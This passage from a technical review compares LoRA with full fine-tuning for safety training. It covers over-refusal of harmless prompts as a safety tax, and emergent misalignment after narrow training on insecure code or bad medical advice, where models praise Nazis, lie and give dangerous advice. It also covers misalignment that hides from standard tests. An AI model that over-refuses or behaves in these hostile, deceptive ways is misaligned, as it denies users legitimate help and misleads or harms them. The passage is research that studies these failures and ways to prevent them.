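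2. Full fine-tuning on the safety task ends at W = Θ_safety. The old weights respond to noise in the safety data, so removing them lowers the loss slightly. Nothing of the base ability remains, and the base loss rises to at least C.
3. LoRA can change only r directions. If the safety task needs r_s of them and r is smaller, the adapter can't learn the task completely.
4. If r is larger than r_s, the adapter first learns the safety task, because that lowers the loss most. It spends the remaining r − r_s directions on erasing the strongest parts of Θ_base.

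When the noise is weak and the safety signal strong enough, the damage to the base task is at most about

C(r − r_s)/d.

Here d is the dimension of the base ability, calculated as the stable rank of Θ_base (not the intrinsic dimension measured with random subspaces). Damage therefore grows with excess rank and shrinks when the base ability is spread over many directions, since each direction then holds less of it.

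For example, let C = 100, s = 1 and σ = 0.1 for both tasks. Suppose refusal needs one direction with a singular value of 10, and the base ability has either 100 directions, each with a singular value of 1, or four directions, each with a singular value of 5. The safety loss starts at 101 and falls to 1 or less in every row after the first.

| Training on the safety task | Base loss, d = 100 | Base loss, d = 4 |
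|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LoRA, rank 2 | 2 | 26 |
| LoRA, rank 5 | 5 | 101 |
| Full fine-tuning | 101 | 101 |

A rank-5 adapter has four more directions than the new behavior needs. Those extra directions do little damage to a base ability that has 100 directions, but they destroy one that has only four. The theory therefore predicts that LoRA can lose its advantage when the base ability is low-dimensional, or when the new behavior needs more rank than the adapter has. Xue and Mirzasoleiman report a predicted failure of this kind in Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model. The result supports the theory, but one small model is limited evidence.

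The theory's main weakness is that it compares the methods after training has fully converged. In the case with 100 base directions, each step of full fine-tuning by gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 removes 20% of the remaining error on refusal but only 0.2% of the remaining old weights. After 20 steps, the safety loss is about 0.9 and the base loss about 1.1, nearly the same as for rank-1 LoRA. Removing 90% of the old weights takes about 1,150 steps. In this model, a developer could avoid most of the damage from full fine-tuning by stopping early.

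Xue and Mirzasoleiman plotted a checkpoint from every pass through the data, and full fine-tuning still looked worse than LoRA. But they used a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵ for both methods, with five passes for full fine-tuning and ten for LoRA. Full fine-tuning usually needs a much lower rate than LoRA, so even its first checkpoint may have been trained more than refusal required.

### Refusal training against jailbreaks

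StrongREJECT and BeaverTails contain mostly plain harmful requests, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman left jailbreaks out of their study. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary chat models on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers, then tested them on jailbreaks. For full fine-tuning, they also tried mixing in 12,000 general instructions, a common way to protect other abilities. The learning rate was 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning and 10⁻⁵ for LoRA, in line with the ten-to-one rule. The table gives results for supervised refusal training, with jailbreak success measured on the WildJailbreak benchmark.

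| Model | Training | Jailbreak success | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.1% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| | Full, safety data | 0.1% | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| | Full, mixed data | 16.3% | 68.8% | 61.4% |
| | LoRA, safety data | 7.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 18.3% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| | Full, safety data | 0.1% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| | Full, mixed data | 15.3% | 63.4% | 42.0% |
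| | LoRA, safety data | 0.5% | 53.5% | 45.6% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 56.7% | 56.8% | 10.0% |
| | Full, safety data | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| | Full, mixed data | 29.4% | 55.5% | 14.4% |
| | LoRA, safety data | 7.2% | 53.4% | 12.6% |

Models trained with LoRA resisted jailbreaks much better than those given full fine-tuning on mixed data, and their mathematics scores stayed close to or above those of the original models. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model showed a similar pattern. Full fine-tuning on safety data alone produced the most resistance to jailbreaks, so in Qwen and Mistral it may have hurt other scores more partly because it taught more refusal. This explanation fits Llama less well, because both methods brought jailbreak success close to zero and only full fine-tuning seriously hurt the other scores.

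Mou and colleagues say they chose the learning rates after many experiments, in which high rates caused forgetting under full fine-tuning and low rates made LoRA learn slowly. They report results at only one rate for each method, so readers can't tell whether full fine-tuning at an even lower rate would have matched LoRA.

LoRA had no such clear advantage when the training method was direct preference optimization (DPO). With safety data alone, jailbreaks succeeded against the Qwen model 29.4% of the time after LoRA and 16.0% after full fine-tuning. For Mistral, the rates were 40.0% and 0.05%. LoRA preserved general abilities better, but it also changed the models' safety less. Full fine-tuning with DPO lowered Qwen's scores by only half a point on MMLU and about 5 points on MATH-500, so the training objective also affected how much general ability was lost.

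### Safety as an add-on

Mou and colleagues propose using adapters as "safety patches" that developers can add whenever they discover new jailbreaks. To test this, they divided 15 types of jailbreak into three groups and trained on one group at a time. Jailbreak success against Qwen fell from 40.1% to 32.6%, then 21.7%, then 14.6%, while its MMLU score fell by only 0.6 points. Jailbreak success against Llama fell from 18.3% to 1.5%, and its MMLU score fell by 0.8 points.

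Full fine-tuning did worse in the same test, especially on MMLU, where Llama's score fell by almost 10 points. However, full fine-tuning used DPO while LoRA used supervised refusal training, so the training method may explain some of the difference. The three rounds also taught closely related skills. When Shuttleworth and colleagues taught six less closely related tasks in a row, LoRA forgot faster than full fine-tuning.

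The explanation that Mou and colleagues offer is geometric. They compared the strongest input directions of each update with those of the original weight matrix, using

similarity = largest entry of V_ΔᵀV₀.

The columns of V_Δ and V₀ are the strongest input singular vectors of the update and the original matrix, usually eight of each. The similarity between the two sets was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. The argument is that if an update responds only to directions the original matrix ignores, the two can't interfere with each other.

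But two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016. LoRA's input directions come from the matrix A, which usually starts out random, so some of this near-perpendicularity may be left over from initialization. Initialization can't fully explain it, because adapters trained on code or finance were less perpendicular to the original weights than the safety adapters were, and did more harm to general abilities. The test also covers only the original matrix's strongest directions, while the inputs an old ability depends on can have components in many others.

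Xue and Mirzasoleiman likewise found less overlap with the original weights under LoRA in most parts of the model, though the difference was sometimes small. They then tried to reduce the overlap further. Adding a penalty during training made little difference, and removing the overlapping part of a finished adapter helped on some benchmarks but not consistently. If overlap were the main cause of the tax, one would expect a clearer benefit.

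### Lost ability or misplaced refusals

A model that refuses a mathematics problem is marked wrong, even if it could have solved it. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, could therefore account for part of the safety tax. The MMLU scores in the table above support this explanation. After full fine-tuning on safety data, Llama scored 9.3% and Mistral 6.3%. A model that had forgotten the answers but still guessed would score near 25%, so these models must often have refused or failed to answer in the expected form. Mou and colleagues read some of the outputs and saw frequent refusals of harmless instructions, but they didn't measure how often the models refused.

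Xue and Mirzasoleiman had the same problem in their programming tests. The standard test software begins each answer with a line introducing a Python script. They removed this line because it made the fully fine-tuned model write code when it would otherwise often have refused. This was a reasonable way to test what users would experience, but the lower scores therefore partly measure willingness to answer. They did not test over-refusal separately.

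Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, measured refusals of harmless requests using XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The reasoning model s1.1-7B originally answered all of them. After full fine-tuning on DirectRefusal, it answered 49.8%, and its average reasoning accuracy fell from 57.8% to 18.5%.

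Over-refusal does not explain all of the tax. On another dataset, R1-ACT, the model learned to judge whether each request was harmful before responding. It still answered 81.2% of the XSTest prompts, but its reasoning accuracy fell to 21.1%, almost as low as after DirectRefusal.

LoRA can also cause severe over-refusal. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 reasoning models on DirectRefusal with rank-32 adapters on some of the attention matrices. Each cell shows the rate before and after training.

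| Model size | Reasoning accuracy | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Harmful answers on WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 45.0% → 40.6% | 5.2% → 83.6% | 52.8% → 36.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 64.9% → 64.0% | 1.2% → 61.6% | 51.1% → 35.8% |
| 4 billion | 74.5% → 74.3% | 0.8% → 32.0% | 43.0% → 36.2% |

The two larger models kept nearly all their reasoning ability, which agrees with Xue and Mirzasoleiman's main result. But the models refused many harmless requests and still gave harmful answers to more than a third of the jailbreak prompts. Testing only mathematics and plain harmful requests would have missed both problems. Lee and colleagues did not run full fine-tuning, so they replicated only half of the original finding.

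The over-refusal seems to come largely from the data. In Lee and colleagues' method, the model writes its own refusals and its own normal answers to harmless requests, then trains on both. With this data, the 1.7-billion-parameter model refused only 2.0% of the XSTest prompts and gave harmful answers to 29.2% of the jailbreaks, with almost the same reasoning accuracy.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with rank-128 LoRA on all linear layers, using a training method designed to make refusals withstand jailbreaks. The two update methods were within about 0.6 points of each other on both general accuracy and attack success averaged over four attacks. LoRA had a higher compliance rate, a sign of less over-refusal. The rate was 97.2% with LoRA and 95.2% with full fine-tuning in Llama3-8B, and 94.4% and 86.1% respectively in Gemma2-9B.

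Results from classifiers that label prompts as safe or unsafe do not support a general rule that LoRA reduces over-refusal. Alderete and colleagues tested four pairs of these classifiers on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The LoRA version wrongly flagged more of them in three pairs and fewer in the fourth. The standard deviation across seeds ranged from 9 to 20 points, so even fairly large differences could be due to chance.

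### Other ways to reduce the tax

Like low rank, safety data in the model's own words can protect reasoning. Huang and colleagues suspected that safety data does less damage when it resembles what the model would write itself. Xie and colleagues tested this by having s1.1-7B rewrite the DirectRefusal answers in its own words, then training it on them by full fine-tuning with the same settings as before. Compared with training on the original answers, reasoning accuracy rose from 18.5% to 48.7%, while the share of safe answers fell only from 99.5% to 96.3%. Lower rank can't explain the improvement, since both runs trained every weight. The result fits the broader finding that a model forgets less when training changes its behavior less.

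Xie and colleagues also trained rank-16 adapters on a version of the model compressed to 4 bits. On the rewritten data, the adapter did better than full fine-tuning, with 98.7% safe answers and 59.2% reasoning accuracy, slightly above the original model's 57.8%. On the original DirectRefusal data, the same setup didn't teach the model to refuse, and the share of safe answers stayed at 38.3%. The adapter's learning rate was 10⁻⁵, a fifth of the rate for full fine-tuning, so it probably had too little training to learn from unfamiliar text. Its reasoning accuracy was 58.0%, but this doesn't show that LoRA avoids the tax, because the model hadn't learned to refuse.

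Full fine-tuning at the usual settings may give a model far more refusal training than it needs. Xie and colleagues found that ten DirectRefusal examples raised the share of safe answers from 38.3% to 89.3%. As they increased the number of examples from 100 to 300 to 600, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. Much of this loss might therefore come from continuing to train after the model has learned to refuse.

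Low-rank safety training can also make models worse at general tasks. *Adaptive and Explicit safe* (2026) used rank-64 LoRA to compare several kinds of safety training for reasoning models. The average score on general tasks was 0.765 before training. It stayed at about 0.764 with the paper's two methods but fell to 0.684 with SafePath, an earlier method that also left the models more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

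Sun and colleagues try to prevent the tax by changing the direction of each update. Let g_s be the gradient of the safety loss, g_r the gradient of the reasoning loss, and η the learning rate. For a small step, the safety update lowers the reasoning score by about −η(g_s·g_r), so it does harm only if the product is negative. In that case, they remove the conflicting part:

g_s′ = g_s − (g_s·g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r.

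If g_s = (3, −1) and g_r = (0, 2), their dot product is −2, and the corrected safety gradient is (3, 0). The update still teaches safety but no longer opposes the reasoning gradient. The formula doesn't limit the update's rank. The paper reports better safety, less over-refusal and no loss of general reasoning in models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. The guarantee covers only the first-order effect of each step, and the method also trains on reasoning problems throughout, which probably helps protect reasoning.

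## Broad misalignment from narrow harmful data

In the refusal experiments, models answered requests they should have turned down. Fine-tuning can also make a model offer harmful ideas that nobody asked for. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broadly harmful or hostile behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Both LoRA and full fine-tuning can cause it, but one detailed comparison found a case where only LoRA did.

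### From insecure code to hostile answers

Betley, Warncke and colleagues discovered the effect in GPT-4o and described it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned the model on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing an undisclosed security flaw. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

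In the usual test, a model answers eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, put the original rate of misaligned answers at roughly 20% for GPT-4o and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model that Betley and colleagues trained with rank-32 LoRA.

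In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight harmful behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate differed widely in which behaviors had increased. So even if LoRA and full fine-tuning produced equal overall rates, their side effects could still differ.

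The harm in the training data can be covert, as in insecure code, where nothing in the text signals it, or overt, as in bad medical advice, where the answers openly recommend dangerous things.

### The persona direction

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to look for what had changed inside GPT-4o. A sparse autoencoder works like a crosscoder but breaks down a single model's activations into features. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had grown most after training on bad advice, and tested each by steering. Adding one of these, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

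Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini when a grader rewarded wrong answers. A reward carries much less information than a full example answer, so Wang and colleagues suggest that training selects a general disposition the model already has. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some of the misaligned models.

A simpler method, the same one that finds the refusal direction, needs no autoencoder. With h again standing for a model's activations, the persona direction is

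p = (average h over misaligned answers) − (average h over aligned answers).

Soligo, Turner and colleagues used this method in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). According to Drake and Eberstadt, Soligo's team took the direction from a rank-1 LoRA version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, used it to steer the original model, and removed it from the rank-1 version and two others. A single direction is unsurprising in a rank-1 model, but its effect on the other two versions is better evidence that different training runs have something in common.

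### Both methods can cause it

Both low-rank and full-parameter fine-tuning can produce emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it with a single rank-1 adapter, which has few trainable parameters. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues also produced it by full fine-tuning, in models of up to 14 billion parameters. Soligo and colleagues later produced it by full fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B, in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026).

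Drake and Eberstadt point out that these full fine-tuning experiments used overtly harmful text, unlike the original experiment with code. They leave unresolved whether full fine-tuning on covertly harmful data would have the same effect in an open model.

### Insecure code in a 32-billion-parameter model

Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B with both LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning on the 6,000 insecure programs, and on 6,000 secure programs as a control. The LoRA adapters had rank 32 and covered all the linear layers. Every training run made one pass through the data, with the same batch size and prompt format. The table shows the percentage of 800 answers that were misaligned, for the instruction-tuned version of the model.

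| Seed | LoRA, insecure code | LoRA, secure code | Full, insecure code | Full, secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.75 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 5.12 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 5.50 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The main estimate, pooled over seeds 1 to 4, is a misalignment rate of 3.4% after LoRA on insecure code and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. The LoRA rate was 3.3 percentage points higher than its secure-code control (95% interval 0.8 to 6.3). For full fine-tuning, the difference was 0.2 points, and the interval included zero. The base model, which had no instruction tuning, showed the same pattern at lower rates (1.8% and 0.1%). But seed 4 showed no effect in the instruction-tuned model, so even LoRA doesn't reliably cause this misalignment.

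Training on bad medical advice had a large effect under both methods. In single runs, LoRA produced 28.5% misaligned answers on the base model and 25.1% on the instruction-tuned model, while full fine-tuning produced 21.3% and 22.1%. Two more seeds of full fine-tuning on the instruction-tuned model gave 18.1% and 17.3%. Training on good medical advice never produced more than 1% misaligned answers.

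With rates this low, the judge's errors could affect the results. Drake and Eberstadt checked 200 answers themselves without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with it on 176. But the judge used the same scoring procedure for both methods, and random errors are unlikely to produce such a consistent gap.

### Was the comparison fair?

LoRA's learning rate was 10⁻⁵, half of full fine-tuning's, although LoRA usually needs a rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Drake and Eberstadt used a LoRA variant that multiplies the low-rank update BA by α/√r instead of α/r. With α = 64 and rank r = 32, the multiplier is 11.3 rather than 2, so early steps change the weights several times as much as in ordinary LoRA.

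Even so, the main learning rate for full fine-tuning, 2×10⁻⁵, was probably too high. The final training loss on insecure code was 0.20 at that rate, 0.18 at 10⁻⁵ and 0.16 at 3×10⁻⁶, the lowest rate tested. Since each run used every example only once, a lower training loss should mostly reflect better learning rather than memorization.

At the lowest learning rate, full fine-tuning reached about the same loss as LoRA models trained with the same software. This is the closest the paper comes to a matched comparison. LoRA models gave misaligned answers 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.75% (six of 800 answers) for full fine-tuning. The secure-code control for full fine-tuning gave two misaligned answers.

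Models trained on code also often answer ordinary questions in code, and the test doesn't count such answers as misaligned. At the main learning rate, the fully fine-tuned model answered in code 702 times out of 800. It is fairer to compare only coherent prose answers, of which 6.1% were misaligned after LoRA (seed 0). After full fine-tuning, the share was 1.6% at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and about 3% at 3×10⁻⁶, though the last figure is based on only 196 prose answers.

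The gap therefore seems real in this model, but the tenfold difference in the headline figures probably overstates it.

### Rank or training strength?

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, misalignment fell as LoRA's rank rose, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Each figure comes from a single run. The result changed when Drake and Eberstadt tried other learning rates, so this trend alone doesn't establish that low rank causes misalignment.

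| Rank | Learning rate | Final training loss | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3×10⁻⁶ | 0.254 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.198 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 1 | 3×10⁻⁵ | 0.179 | 3.8% | 19.6% |
| 64 | 3×10⁻⁶ | 0.155 | 5.1% | 8.1% |
| 64 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.145 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| 64 | 3×10⁻⁵ | 0.142 | 0.6% | 1.7% |

At the lowest learning rate, rank 64 caused more misalignment than rank 1, because the rank-1 adapter had learned almost nothing. In prose answers, misalignment rose as the training loss fell, then declined as the loss fell further. An adapter might become misaligned when it has partly learned the task, then less so as it learns more. Every rank-64 run ended with a lower loss than every rank-1 run, so these experiments can't separate rank from training strength. Drake and Eberstadt therefore attribute the pattern to the overall "dose" of training.

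If full fine-tuning simply went further along the same path, it should pass through the misaligned phase too. Drake and Eberstadt tested eight checkpoints from one full fine-tuning run and never found more than 0.75% misaligned answers. At the first checkpoint, after 11 steps, the model still answered mostly in prose, so code answers couldn't have hidden much misalignment. The insecure share of the model's code rose from 3.1% at step 11 to 13.9% at step 67. Unless the misaligned phase began and ended within the first ten steps, full fine-tuning reached the behavior by a different route.

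They also tested whether full fine-tuning avoids misalignment because it makes larger changes to the weights. They added a penalty to the training loss,

λ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where θ₀ is the list of original weights and θ the current one. As λ rose from 0 to 10⁻², misalignment stayed between 0.1% and 1.1%. This is weaker evidence than it first appears. The share of insecure code fell from 9.9% to 1.1% at the mildest penalty and to zero at the two stronger ones. Most of the penalized models therefore hadn't learned the narrow behavior from which broad misalignment might have spread.

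Misalignment didn't fall as rank increased in smaller models. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 stayed at or below about 2% misalignment at every rank, although Drake and Eberstadt tried only one learning rate and one seed at each size. A fine-tuned Gemma-2-27B model learned to write insecure code but gave misaligned answers 1.7% of the time, against 0.5% for its control, a difference that could be due to chance. Low rank alone is therefore not enough to cause emergent misalignment from covert data.

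### Movement toward the persona

Drake and Eberstadt also measured how far each method moved the model along the persona direction p. They averaged the activation difference δ over a set of texts and calculated its cosine similarity with p. A positive value means fine-tuning moved the model toward the persona.

| Training on insecure code | Texts used to find p | Independent texts |
|---|---|---|
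| LoRA, rank 1 | +0.17 | −0.03 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | +0.05 | −0.08 |
| Full | −0.10 | −0.21 |

On the first set of texts, LoRA moved the model toward the persona and full fine-tuning moved it away. On the independent texts, every version of the instruction-tuned model moved away, though full fine-tuning still moved it furthest. The order of the methods is therefore more trustworthy than the direction of movement, since LoRA's direction changed between the two sets. On the first set, full fine-tuning on secure code also moved the model away from the persona, by nearly as much as insecure code did (a cosine of −0.065 on average, against −0.073 for insecure code). The movement must be a general effect of this kind of training, not a specific defense against learning from bad code.

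They then examined the weights. For a persona direction p of length 1 and a matrix whose output has d numbers, they calculated

concentration = ‖pᵀΔW‖² / (‖ΔW‖²/d).

A random direction would have a concentration of about 1. The concentration was 3.7 for LoRA on insecure code, 1.7 for LoRA on secure code, and 1.4 for full fine-tuning on either. The insecure-code LoRA update thus lies more along the persona direction than along a random one, but since d is 5,120 in this model, the persona direction accounts for only about 0.07% of the update's squared size. This measure is separate from intruder dimensions, which depend on how an update compares with the original weights.

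These results are partly circular because Drake and Eberstadt estimated p from the answers of misaligned LoRA models. As a check, they built a second persona vector from the original model by instructing it to be evil or ethical. Contrary to their prediction, LoRA's updates were not concentrated on this vector.

Both vectors could nevertheless cause misalignment. Adding p to a model that had not been trained on insecure code produced misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction of the same size. The second vector raised the rate from zero to 11.5% in the original instruction-tuned model, where p had no effect at the same size. In a model fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice, removing the persona direction estimated from that model's own answers cut the misalignment rate from 21.4% to 9.8%. The persona therefore probably consists of several partly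 related directions.

### A shortcut for small updates

Drake and Eberstadt propose that low-rank fine-tuning reuses a general disposition the model already has, while full fine-tuning can learn a narrow behavior. A model that writes insecure code without warning the user may have learned a specific coding habit or become generally malicious. The second change may be easier to make with a small adapter, because it only requires strengthening an existing disposition. Full fine-tuning has enough freedom to learn the habit directly. Training on bad medical advice causes misalignment under both methods because, on this account, learning to give such advice already brings the model close to general malice.

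They looked for the shortcut by pushing the original model's activations toward the persona and measuring the training loss. The loss on insecure code fell, with a slope of −0.52, while pushing in a random direction had almost no effect. But the loss on secure code also fell, with a slope of −0.37, even though training on secure code caused no misalignment. Most of the apparent benefit of the persona direction must therefore come from something both kinds of code share.

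The same test gave more encouraging results across datasets. It measured how strongly the loss still depended on the persona direction after full fine-tuning, ignoring the sign of the slope.

| Training data | Size of slope | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Advice on extreme sports | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Risky financial advice | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7% |

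Ranking the datasets by slope gave the correct order, but ranking them by how openly harmful the data was rated did not. With only four datasets, though, a random ranking would be correct one time in 24. The slopes are also measured on models that have already been trained, so a developer couldn't use them in this form to screen data before training.

Training loss is a more serious problem for the theory that full fine-tuning avoids misalignment by building a better solution to the coding task. Such a solution should fit the data at least as well as LoRA's, but at the main settings full fine-tuning had a higher loss, at 0.20–0.22 compared with 0.16–0.17 for LoRA trained with the same software. Lowering the learning rate removed the difference but didn't give full fine-tuning a clear advantage. Soligo and colleagues had already argued that the generally misaligned solution has a lower loss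 than the narrow one and is easier to learn. Consistent with this, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found no strong runs that fitted the narrow data equally well while keeping the model better aligned on other questions.

GPT-4o may be a counterexample. Ibrahim and colleagues state that OpenAI's fine-tuning interface updates every weight. If it did so when Betley and colleagues used it, full fine-tuning on insecure code made about 20% of GPT-4o's answers misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that insecure code may lie closer to general malice in GPT-4o than in Qwen, but they can't measure this, and the explanation would make the theory compatible with almost any result.

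### Code, advice and the format of the data

Format could also explain the contrast between covert and overt data. Insecure code and medical advice differ in format as well as in how obvious the harm is, and the eight test questions look much more like requests for advice than like programming tasks.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, show that changing the format of datasets while keeping their content reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. For example, they turned bad medical advice into code. They also found that a fine-tuned model was most misaligned on prompts whose representations in the original model were close to those of the training data. The average rank correlation between this distance and misalignment was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data.

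Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, used LoRA to train each model on one kind of task in one subject, such as giving medical advice or summarizing financial texts. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts on the same subject.

These results fit Drake and Eberstadt's idea that the distance between training data and test questions matters, but they cast doubt on the existence of a single general persona. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the persona direction from bad medical advice and the one from insecure code had a cosine similarity of about −0.04. When Li and colleagues removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, misalignment increased.

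Other details of the data can mislead researchers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost at once, but that this was largely an artifact of differences in response length. Such artifacts can't easily explain why LoRA and full fine-tuning differed on identical data, though they could explain why the difference appeared with code and not with medical advice. A useful test would be to train models by both methods on bad medical advice written as code.

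### Presenting the bad code as requested

One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts ask for the unwanted behavior. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompt said that the model always speaks Spanish, the model answered in English when tested without that prompt, but often still used capitals. They suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less.

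Drake and Eberstadt used a special prompt to present the insecure code as something the user had requested for a legitimate security exercise. Misalignment after rank-32 LoRA fell from 4.75% to 0%, and two more seeds also gave no misaligned answers. The models still wrote coherent code, but the share of insecure code they produced without the prompt fell from 27.8% to 9.7%. The method therefore also suppressed part of the narrow behavior, which may be welcome in practice but makes it harder to tell what prevented the broad effect.

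A model that scores 0% may still be misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions were wrapped in text that resembled the training prompts. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect (0.3%). *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings back suppressed behavior more strongly when the model's internal representation of it is similar to that of the training prompt.

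Diluting the bad data can hide misalignment in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 25% of the time when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python code.

This matters for comparing update methods because the standard questions never mention code. Qwen's low misalignment rate after full fine-tuning could mean that the model learned only a narrow coding habit, or broader misalignment that appears only in coding contexts. Asking the same questions in a coding template after both methods would help distinguish these possibilities.

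Another option is to penalize KL divergence from the original model. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that this suppresses emergent misalignment, but that the misalignment returns after a little training without the penalty.

### Blocking the persona direction

Drake and Eberstadt also tried to prevent the shortcut directly. During LoRA training on insecure code, they removed the persona direction from the activations in a few late layers:

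h′ = h − (h·p)p,

where p has length 1. They then tested the model without this intervention. Across three seeds, misalignment was between 0.8% and 1.6%, compared with 4.4% to 6.0% when they blocked a random direction instead. In the first seed, the share of insecure code was 8.0%, against 10.4% with the random direction, so the model kept most of the narrow behavior. Casademunt and colleagues had earlier reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold with a similar method, using directions they found by interpreting the model's activations.

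Pushing against the persona had the opposite effect, increasing misalignment in models trained on bad medical advice. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a fixed amount of the persona direction from the activations throughout full fine-tuning, but not during testing. Average misalignment over three seeds rose from 19.2% to 28.4% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from 24.2% to 49.7% in the 7-billion-parameter model. Subtracting a random direction didn't raise misalignment.

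For example, suppose the training data favors an activation of 2 along the persona direction, and the experimenter subtracts 3 at every step. The model would then have to learn to produce 5 to end up with 2, and when the subtraction stops, the activation would rise to 5. Blocking, by contrast, removes whatever the model produces along the direction, so producing more brings no benefit in training.

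Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing the persona direction helps with covert data but can backfire with overt data. Their experiments don't fully support this rule, because the intervention, the data and the update method all changed together. They blocked the direction in LoRA models trained on code, but subtracted it in fully fine-tuned models trained on medical advice. Blocking the direction under both update methods while training on bad medical advice would show whether overt data causes the failure.

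## How far a learned trait spreads

If one fine-tuned model gives more bad advice than another, it may have learned the trait more strongly, or the trait may have spread further beyond the topic of the training data. Most comparisons of LoRA and full fine-tuning can't distinguish these explanations. Mukherjee and colleagues separate them by measuring how often a model shows a trait on other topics, given how often it shows the trait on the training topic. In their tests, unsafe behavior spread about as far with LoRA as with full fine-tuning.

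### The experiment

The researchers fine-tuned five chat models: Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-3-7B, and Falcon Mamba 7B, which doesn't use attention. To teach unsafe behavior, they used bad advice about either medicine or extreme sports, such as telling a beginner at skateboarding to start with flights of stairs and skip the protective gear. They then tested each model on the other topic and on cooking, home repairs, cybersecurity and social life. To teach sycophancy, they used answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief about either law or medicine, and they tested on the other topic and on finance, security and sports. This gave ten pairs of training and test topics for unsafe behavior and eight for sycophancy.

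The learning rates ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻², and the LoRA ranks from 1 to 256, with adapters on every linear layer. Some of the models hardly learned the trait, while others showed it almost every time. Each method therefore produced a curve of results, so the comparison didn't depend on finding an equally good learning rate for both.

### The probit line

Percentages can't go below 0 or above 100, so a plot of one rate against another tends to bend near the ends. The probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, stretches the ends out. Φ(z) is the share of a bell-shaped normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations from its mean, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1, and 16% into about −1. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line

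Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) = α + β Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain).

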